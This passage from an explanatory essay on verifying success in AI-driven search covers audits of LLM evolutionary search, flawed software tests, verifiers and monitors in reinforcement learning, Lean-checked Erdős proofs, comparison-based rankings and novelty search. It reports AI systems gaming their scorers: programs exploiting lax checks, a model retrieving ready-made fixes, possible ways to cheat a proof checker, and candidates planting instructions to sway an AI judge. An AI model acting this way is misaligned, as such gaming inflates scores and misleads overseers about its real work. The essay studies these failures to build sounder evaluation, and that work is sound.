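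Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, showed what happens when an evaluator misses something. They re-examined 600 runs of LLM-driven evolutionary search, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of five tasks and three methods. The methods were OpenEvolve, which is an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, and the newer EvoX and AdaEvolve. They compared these with independent sampling, in which the same model attempted each task 8,000 times, given only the task description each time.

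In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions for high throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling. It did so by scheduling only three transactions, which the scorer allowed. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted only schedules that included all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

Only three of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with a program that used the exploit. But people judge a search by its best result, so three were enough to produce the headline figure. Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit.

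Here are all five tasks. The ratios divide evolution's best score by independent sampling's, after the audit and at equal computing cost:

| Task | Aim | Ratio, by method | What the scorer wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | High throughput | 1.02 to 1.04 | Schedules with 3 of the 300 transactions |
| Cloudcast | Broadcast data cheaply | 0.99 to 1.05 | Plans that sent no data or misstated their price |
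| PRISM | Serve language-model requests quickly | 1.00 | Programs that served 2% of requests |
| Circle packing | Large total radius | 1.01 to 1.04 | Nothing |
| Heilbronn problem | Place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | 1.23 to 1.28 | Nothing |

The Cloudcast exploit was harder to catch. The simulator calculated each plan's price from network data that the program itself had submitted, so false data produced a false price. Running the program again gave the same wrong price. Oved and colleagues found the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

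The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their scorers checked the output before scoring it. But circle packing can still be exploited. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran a similar search on the 26-circle problem with agents that could read files and run code, some programs scored above ten billion. Circles that don't overlap can't cover more area than the unit square that contains them, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. The group had to throw out every score above 3.

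A second agent also inspected each program for cheating. It rejected about 8% of the programs in one setting and 17% in another when a stronger model wrote them, and none when a cheaper model did. This fits some of the earlier evidence that more capable models cheat more, but it comes from one task with two runs per setting.

### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

Oved and colleagues also corrected how researchers usually measure the computation a search uses. Most studies give evolution and independent sampling the same number of attempts. But each evolutionary attempt uses a long prompt containing earlier programs, so it takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), while an independent sample takes 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of attempts, evolution therefore uses nearly six times as many tokens.

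At equal token cost and with the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method. In a twelfth, sampling was slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues think that repeatedly improving a good program continues to help on that problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt does almost as well.

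The audit seems to have mattered more than the switch from counting attempts to counting tokens, despite the paper's title. After the audit, the average ratio was 1.09 at equal numbers of attempts and 1.07 at equal numbers of tokens. Eleven of the 15 pairs were already within 5% before the switch.

The comparison also favours sampling, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. They stopped each comparison when their pool of samples ran out, after using only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still getting better, so they treat evolution's margins as lower bounds. The choice of model also matters. The main results come from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. With Google's gemini-2.5-flash on the first three tasks, evolution won by 30% on average, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast.

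### Tests that are wrong

Most programming tasks don't come with a simple mathematical requirement, so people check programs with tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An incorrect program can still pass, which is a false positive, or a correct program can fail, which is a false negative.

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts delivery times, and the only test uses the input 40, 20 and 30. A function that always returns 20, 30, 40 will pass, which is a false positive. Suppose a second test uses an empty list and requires the message "no deliveries", which is not in the task description. A correct function that returns an empty list will fail, which is a false negative.

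A long search makes false positives more likely. Suppose 5% of wrong programs pass a set of tests, and a model writes 50 independent programs for a problem it cannot solve. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

False negatives distort measurements of what models can do. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used 500-problem version of SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

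*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes a similar pattern in training data. The team built an AI judge to look for faulty tasks and found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it usually solved. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the model could not read, and some tests expected a typo in the output. A zero success rate may therefore mean that the problem is hard or that the tests are broken.

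Removing the faulty tasks before training improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. But the judge was noticeably worse at spotting tests that didn't match the instructions than at spotting unclear instructions. Detecting a mismatch required working out both what the task meant and what the tests covered.

### Verifiers that change during training

The Qwen Team wants three things from a verifier. Scalability means that it is cheap enough to run throughout training. Faithfulness means that it reflects what the user really wants. Robustness means that its judgements stay reliable when a model is trying to get a high score. The team argues that the usual verifiers each lack one of the three:

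| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | No, they cover little of what the user wants | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests did not always judge solutions fairly in one of the team's own experiments. The team used reinforcement learning to train a model called Qwen-Turbo to fix software bugs, rewarding it according to test results. They had already removed later changes from each project's history, so that the model could not find the fix there, and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. In the training data, the model still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

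The team then added a monitor that looked at everything the model did during an attempt, including the commands it ran and the pages it opened. If this matched a known shortcut, such as searching for the original fix, the model lost some of its reward. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for new shortcuts and the team added them to the list. Here are the results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench:

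| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have picked the model trained without the monitor.

The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% is impressive, but the same monitor counted the shortcuts and penalised them in training. A model could lower the count by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones the monitor misses, and a missed shortcut would appear in the first row as legitimate work. The result would be more convincing if the shortcuts had been counted by a separate reviewer whose judgements weren't used in training.

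From this and three other studies, the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. At first, a verifier guides the model towards better work. Eventually the model learns to exploit the verifier, or does so well that the scores no longer separate good work from better. Someone has to improve the verifier before the model can make further progress, and the cycle repeats.

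In the team's work on web pages, models learned to write longer and longer code when the judge looked only at code and screenshots, because longer code raised their scores. The team replaced that judge with one that operated the page in a browser, and the length stayed stable.

Revising a verifier doesn't always improve it, though. For large programming projects, the team wrote five successive sets of instructions for an AI evaluator and measured how often it picked the best of up to four attempts. Its accuracy rose from 57.9% with the first set to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added more detailed rules.

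The evidence for changing verifiers is good where the aim is hard to write down, as in most software. But the team goes too far in calling reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising an imperfect score. It cites Skalse and colleagues, who showed only that hacking is almost always possible. Nor does every problem need a changing verifier. The rule for checking a cap set will stay the same however good the models become, though the computer running the check may need better protection.

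### Why checking can be easier than finding

Problems like these, which include factoring, are the best case against the claim that defining success is the hard part.

Computer scientists describe the gap between checking and finding with two classes of yes-or-no questions, P and NP. A question is in P if an algorithm can always answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in a number of steps limited in the same way.

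For example, a schedule can prove that two vans can complete a list of deliveries within a given time. Checking a schedule for forty deliveries takes about forty additions, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible schedules. Some methods avoid trying them all, though nobody knows one that is fast for every list of deliveries when the times can be very long numbers.

Every question in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer quickly needs no evidence to confirm it. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P. If they are right, some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but that no method can always find quickly.

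Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line, in time that depends mainly on its length. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, and a proof checker returns only a pass or a fail, like the all-or-nothing score on the 40-bit string.

This is consistent with the Qwen Team's claim that checking code has become harder than writing it. An NP problem comes with an exact statement of what the evidence must show. The Qwen Team means checking whether a program does what its user wants, and users often can't say exactly what that is until they see a program that gets it wrong.

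### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which shaped whole fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them. In August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses these conjectures to test AI models. To succeed, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

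Earlier tests built on open problems required an object, such as a graph, that a program could check directly. Adamczewski and Bloom list several difficulties with this. Most open problems require a general proof instead of an object. If the object doesn't exist, the task is impossible, and the designers of one such test estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are impossible for this reason. Those designers also had to withdraw two problems because the checking programs might have rejected correct solutions. With Lean, a model can show that a conjecture is false by proving its negation, and the same checker works for every problem.

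Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

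One of the five, a problem dating from 1931, was the first on Bloom's list. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different selections have the same sum, and the problem is to find how small N can be. Powers of two work, so a set of four numbers can be 1, 2, 4 and 8, with N equal to 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, which lowers N to 7. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets with N below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

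This claim needed a proof because it covers every possible fraction, so no program could have confirmed it by checking one set of numbers. The model disproved the conjecture in two of its four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI as of October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the rapid progress in mathematics partly to answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.

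The other 51 conjectures are strong counterexamples to the idea that defining success is the hard part. Each had an exact definition of success from the start, but no one had met it by late October. Many of them have also taken a lot of effort without success. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved.

Some of these failures may be due to the test, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on results missing from Lean's library. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. So the low scores show how hard it is to both find and formalise a proof within the budget, and the mathematics may be easier than they suggest.

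Defining success also took work, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement matches what Erdős meant. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing library. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Epoch AI announced the test, it warned that some might still contain errors.

Erdős's wording was sometimes unclear. An earlier AI project tackled his conjecture about the "density" of a set of numbers. The system disproved the conjecture under one meaning of the word and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of such problems when he compiled his list.

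A model could cheat the Lean proof checker by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the conjecture as an assumption, or switching off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a program that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and checks the whole proof again in a separate environment. Users still have to trust Lean and this program, but not the model.

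These precautions took far less effort than solving the problems, so for the Erdős conjectures, finding the answer is the harder part. But this comparison leaves out the work Erdős did in thinking of the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

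## Ranking candidates against one another

No program can check whether one short story is better than another, or whether a research idea is worth pursuing, the way Lean checks a proof. People also find it hard to score such things. A teacher may not know whether an essay deserves 71 or 74, and a stricter colleague might give it 60, but both may still agree on which of two essays is better. A search that selects by tournament needs only comparisons like this, so it might seem that the designer doesn't have to define success.

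*Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, cites earlier studies in which comparisons tended to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgements. But 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs, and a designer who can run only some of those comparisons needs a way to turn the results into a ranking.

### From comparisons to ratings

The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every candidate a strength, s, and assumes that

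P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

If two candidates have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. A candidate whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose strength is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Not every pair has to be compared directly, because A's wins over B and B's wins over C are also evidence about how A compares with C. *Ideation Arena* (2026) uses this method to rank language models by experts' votes on the models' research ideas.

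Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same model on a different scale. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives ratings R with

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Ratings can also change after every match. *SciArena* (2025) gives the rule as

new R_A = R_A + K · (result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets how fast ratings move. Suppose A has 1200 points, B has 1400 and K is 32. A's expected result is 0.24. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and B loses as many. If B wins, only about 8 points change hands, because that result was likely.

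Updating in this way makes the ratings depend on the order of the matches. If two candidates start at 1200 and each beats the other once, the winner of the second match finishes three points ahead. Fitting the ratings to all the results at once removes this effect.

However the ratings are computed, only the differences between them matter. Adding 500 points to every candidate's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating has meaning only relative to the others in its pool.

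### When no single ranking exists

Dice A (2, 4, 9), B (1, 6, 8) and C (3, 5, 7) each have three equally likely faces. A and B can land in nine ways. A wins the three in which it shows 9 and the two in which it shows 2 or 4 and B shows 1, so it beats B with probability 5/9. By the same kind of count, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these odds only if its ratings satisfy s_A > s_B, s_B > s_C and s_C > s_A, which is impossible. If every pair meets equally often, the best fit gives all three dice the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. If A and B meet twice as often as the other pairs do, the best fit ranks A first and B last, even though the dice have not changed.

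A common shortcut is to compare every candidate with one fixed baseline, but the ranking can then depend on which baseline is used. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then using A as the baseline makes C look best and B worst. Switching the baseline to B makes A look best and C worst, and switching it to C makes B look best and A worst. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes an earlier finding that preferences in AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares other models' answers, were circular often enough to make the ranking sensitive to the choice of baseline.

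Ratings can mislead even without a circle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, B wins 74% of its matches and A only 51%, so B gets the highest rating even though A beats it more than half the time. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives a condition that rules this out. If X beats Y more than half the time and Y beats Z more than half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. If this condition holds and every pairing is equally likely, Elo ratings recover the true order after enough matches.

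If no rival usually beats candidate A but candidate B wins the most matches overall, the right choice depends on which of those two results the evaluator wants, and running more matches would not settle that.

### Opponents that also evolve

In coevolution, a candidate's score is its record against other candidates that are evolving at the same time. This suits games and problems in which one population proposes solutions and another proposes tests. In 1990, for example, Danny Hillis evolved sorting procedures against lists that were evolving to be hard to sort. Noble's lecture notes *Co-evolutionary Design II* describe the hoped-for result as a target that is reachable, relevant and moving. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and, like the models that always scored zero, gets no guidance, whereas small improvements can win games against other beginners.

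*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) studies what goes wrong, using games so simple that the true quality of every candidate is known. In the first game, a candidate is a whole number from 0 to 100, and higher numbers are better. Noble describes two populations of 25 candidates. When each candidate met 15 opponents from the other population, both populations reached the maximum.

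When each candidate met only one opponent, the populations periodically fell into what researchers call disengagement, where one population wins every contest. This happens if every number in one population is larger than every number in the other. Candidates within a population then have equal scores, so selection can't favor any of them and random mutations accumulate.

Other versions of the game gave each candidate ten numbers, which can stand for ten skills. In one version, the winner was the player with the higher number in the skill where the two differed most. A player with 9 in one skill and 1 in the other nine would therefore beat a player with 4 in every skill, even though the winner's total is 18 and the loser's is 40. The populations specialised in a few skills at a time and never produced good all-rounders.

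In another version, a match depended on the skill in which the players were most alike, and this produced circles. Here is an example with two skills, in which P has 2 and 8, Q has 6 and 7, and R has 3 and 5:

- P beats Q, by 8 to 7 in the second skill.
- R beats P, by 3 to 2 in the first skill.
- Q beats R, by 7 to 5 in the second skill.

A search that starts with Q and always moves to a player that beats the current one goes to P, then to R, then back to Q. The first two moves lower the total from 13 to 10 and then to 8, even though the new player wins each time. In the ten-skill game, true quality also fell, which Noble attributes to the contests themselves and not to random drift.

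Win rates don't reveal such a decline. When two populations play only each other, their combined win rate is always 50%, whether they are beginners or experts. Replaying the current champion against earlier ones can expose a circle, since R would lose to Q. But a champion that beats all its ancestors may still lose to a kind of opponent that never appeared during evolution.

### Archives and fixed opponents

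One remedy is to keep old opponents. Christopher Rosin's "hall of fame", from 1997, stores the best candidate of each generation, and new candidates play against a sample of these as well as against their contemporaries. This makes it harder for a population to lose an old skill. But as the archive grows, current opponents can matter less and less, until the search is close to one with a fixed score.

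An archive also doesn't determine how to rank candidates that beat one another in a circle. If it contains all three dice, each of them beats one, loses to one and draws with itself. Ficici and Pollack therefore designed an archive that stores a mixture of candidates, with a probability of playing each. A player who picks one of the three dice at random for every match wins as often as they lose against any of them, while a player who always uses the same die loses to one of the others 5/9 of the time. In such a game, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average is a Nash equilibrium. Ficici and Pollack say the stored mixture approaches the quality of an equilibrium without getting worse along the way. They tested both their archive and the hall of fame on Watson and Pollack's circular game.

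A mixture of strategies suits a poker player, who can vary her play from hand to hand, but it is less useful to someone who has to build one bridge. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) extends the idea by measuring the performance of whole populations, on the grounds that individual performance is hard to define when strategies beat each other in a cycle.

Ficici calls the rule for what counts as a solution the solution concept. The rule could select the candidate with the most wins, a candidate that no other candidate usually beats, or a mixture of candidates. He showed that whether the best solution an algorithm reports keeps improving over time depends on the solution concept. The one built into conventional coevolution does not guarantee this improvement. A designer who lets candidates compete in order to avoid defining success still has to define it by choosing a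 solution concept.

Fixed test opponents provide an outside measure because they never evolve. In the 1990s, for example, researchers who coevolved backgammon players tested them against an existing program. This method fails when the opponents are so weak that every candidate beats them or so strong that every candidate loses. As a compromise, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) propose in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* that the search keep certain "marker" individuals across generations as reference points and replace them cautiously.

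### Reward models from human comparisons

If people judge the matches, the standard of comparison no longer evolves with the candidates. But people are too slow to judge every match in a long search. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues dealt with this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the origin of the method now common in language-model training:

1. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one.
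2. A network called a reward model learns to score clips so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the person's choices.
3. The agent trains on the network's scores.
4. The person compares new clips, and the network learns from those as well.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward for a good backflip by hand would be difficult.

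For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training reduces

−log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer).

If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 points and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 1.31.

Only differences count in comparisons, so a reward model trained on them can rank two answers without indicating whether either is good enough. Experts in *Ideation Arena* could vote that both ideas were bad, but the main analysis counts this as a draw, the same as if both had been excellent.

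The size of a difference in scores is also hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, correcting the mistake raises the score by 4.6 points. If doctors split 70 to 30 over which of two treatments to recommend, the treatment most of them prefer scores only 0.85 points higher. A search that adds up these points would therefore give more weight to correcting the spelling than to choosing the treatment.

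Combining several people's preferences can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A reward model has to give each answer a single number, so it cannot represent the cycle.

A comparison doesn't record why someone preferred one candidate to another. A network can therefore learn to reward length when people were choosing candidates for their accuracy. This is one possible source of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

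### OpenAI's goblins

An accidental preference of this kind can stay hidden for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select for a playful style. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

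OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI does not explain how it built this "reward signal", so it may not have come from human comparisons. But it had the same weakness, because a high score for a playful answer does not show which part of the answer was playful in the way the designer wanted.

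The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contained creatures, the model mentioned creatures more often, and some of its outputs became training examples for later models. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. The evidence for this loop is circumstantial, but the loop would explain why GPT-5.5, which launched without a Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

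OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added a written instruction for its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about animals or creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026).

### Language models as judges

Many developers now have a language model make the comparisons because it is cheaper and faster than people. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists known biases of such judges: sensitivity to the order of the candidates and a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own writing.

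These biases can change a ranking considerably. If a judge picks the second of two equally good answers 60% of the time, an answer that always appears second gains about 70 Elo points. Running each comparison in both orders, and counting a changed verdict as a draw, largely removes this advantage. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a search can always add more words.

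Judges can also contradict themselves. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a conflict as a case where a judge's scores for two answers don't match its direct comparison of them. For example, a judge might give one answer 4 out of 5 and the other 3, then prefer the one it scored lower. This strict definition also includes cases where a judge gives both answers a 4 and then prefers one, although this may only mean that a five-point scale is too coarse.

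Circular preferences are more common when candidates are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency is therefore a poor measure of a judge, because the comparisons that produce most of it often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. This is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to rank a wide range of models, but less reassuring for a search, which discards weak candidates early and then has to choose among close ones.

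A candidate can also influence the judge directly, because the judge has to read it. A text might include a claim that experts have confirmed its conclusions, or an instruction to prefer it. If either sways the judge, the ranking rewards something other than the quality of the work. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a search that keeps whatever wins can find persuasive phrases by trial and error.

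One defence is to use several judges. *Who can we trust?* combines the verdicts of different language models and estimates how reliable each one is. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but not if they all rank long answers too highly.

Another defence is a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. It makes the judge consider the same things for every pair and lets the designer see which criterion decided the result. Emergency departments similarly use standard forms so that staff rank patients consistently. But more detail does not always help. The Qwen Team found that extra rules made its evaluator less accurate. A candidate can also meet every criterion and still be poor, because a rubric is itself a written definition of success.

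A rubric also can't supply facts that the judge lacks. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked a language-model reviewer to rate the novelty of ideas that had already been published. The reviewer gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool, and 2.38 when it could search the literature.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist, built at Google, is a group of language-model agents that propose, review and rank scientific hypotheses. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The system compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated multi-turn debates, and lower-ranked ones in a single step. Gottweis and colleagues found that the debates made the judge more accurate on high-quality ideas and reduced its preference for whichever idea was presented second. Other agents then write new hypotheses based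 on the leading ones, while the old ones stay in the tournament as an archive.

Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a language model decided the matches and the system kept building on the winners. Ratings would also rise if the hypotheses only came to fit that model's judging habits better. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

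The researchers therefore ran the system on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. They grouped its answers into 50-point rating bands, and the higher bands tended to be more accurate. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is the best evidence that the ratings track quality, but it comes from multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer often contains an error that a debate can expose. It may not carry over to new hypotheses, which can be free of obvious errors and still be false.

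Experts also ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced them. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. But four systems ranked at random would each average 2.5, and the other three together must have averaged about 2.55. With 11 goals, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

Oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia with existing drugs to test, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in a dish. Because both the ratings and the oncologists had selected these drugs, the tests cannot separate the value of the ratings from that of the oncologists' judgement. Testing some low-ranked drugs as well would have helped to separate the two.

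## Searching for what is new instead of a fixed target

The oncologists who tested Co-Scientist's suggestions wanted drugs that inhibit cancer cells, and they could test for that. Someone who wants a new kind of melody has no such test. If she could describe the melody well enough to score candidates against it, she would already have done most of the composing. She could instead search for melodies that share the features of good ones so far, but that would tend to return more of the same.

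Someone who can't define a good melody may still recognise one. Some researchers have therefore stopped using a fixed target and searched instead for candidates that differ from earlier ones or that someone finds interesting.

### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that scoring candidates by their closeness to an ambitious target is a poor way to reach it. Such a score favours candidates that already resemble the target, but the intermediate forms that lead to it, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like it. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you have to push them together first, which seems to make things worse.

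This is the problem of deceptive scores again, and it is expected to get worse as goals become more ambitious. Some researchers train their systems in stages, rewarding each stepping stone in turn, but this requires a designer who knows the stepping stones, and nobody knows them in advance for a really new result.

### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the target when it chooses parents:

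1. The designer picks a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the place where the robot stopped.
2. The program runs each candidate and compares its description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. The candidates that differ most from their nearest neighbours become parents.
4. Any candidate that is novel enough also joins the archive, so the search can't keep returning to an old behaviour and counting it as new.
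5. The program checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μ_k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i).

Suppose four robots stop 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. The robot at 2 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. The robot at 10 metres is 7 and 8 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 7.5 and it is much more likely to become a parent, wherever the exit is.

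Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for new behaviors wouldn't wander forever, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. A two-legged robot can fall over in a few different ways, but after that it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### The maze experiment

The experiment compared three ways of evolving a small neural network to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. The first version scored each robot by the straight-line distance from its finishing position to the goal. The second, novelty search, used the finishing position as the behaviour description. The third chose parents at random. Everything else was the same, and each version had 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials on each of two mazes. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, but in the hard one the robot had to move much further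 away from the goal before it could reach it.

| Parents chosen by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for closeness, which doesn't change the conclusion.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search for closeness needed about 56,000.

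The hard maze favours novelty search because Lehman and Stanley designed it to be deceptive. A designer with a map could remove the deception by measuring the distance to the goal along the corridors. But drawing that map means solving the maze, so the result still matters for problems that nobody has solved.

A second experiment used a harder task, getting a two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when walkers were scored on distance. The best novelty search walker covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the other method.

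### Choosing what counts as different

One objection is that novelty search still relies on the designer's judgement, because the designer chooses how to describe behaviour. Finishing position is a natural choice for a maze because the goal is a position. Lehman and Stanley accept that the description must suit the problem, and they tried several others on the hard maze. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid and recording only the final square also worked, even with four squares. But when they described each robot by its straight-line distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This description treats robots in opposite corners as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can overlook a position that leads to the goal because it has already found a dead end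 at the same distance.

The success of a search for novelty can depend heavily on how behaviour is described. In the 40-bit trap, the string of all ones scores best, but among the other strings, those with fewer ones score higher. If the description is the number of ones in a string, there are 41 possible behaviours, and a search for new behaviours should soon reach all ones. If the description is the whole string, there are 1.1 trillion possible behaviours, and searching for novelty doesn't favour all ones over any other new string.

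Novelty search also becomes less effective when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so a robot could drive off into empty space and keep stopping in new places. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2.

They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary search to tune its best results. They also admit that it can produce endless behaviours that bore a human observer, such as robots stopping in slightly different parts of the same maze.

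### MAP-Elites

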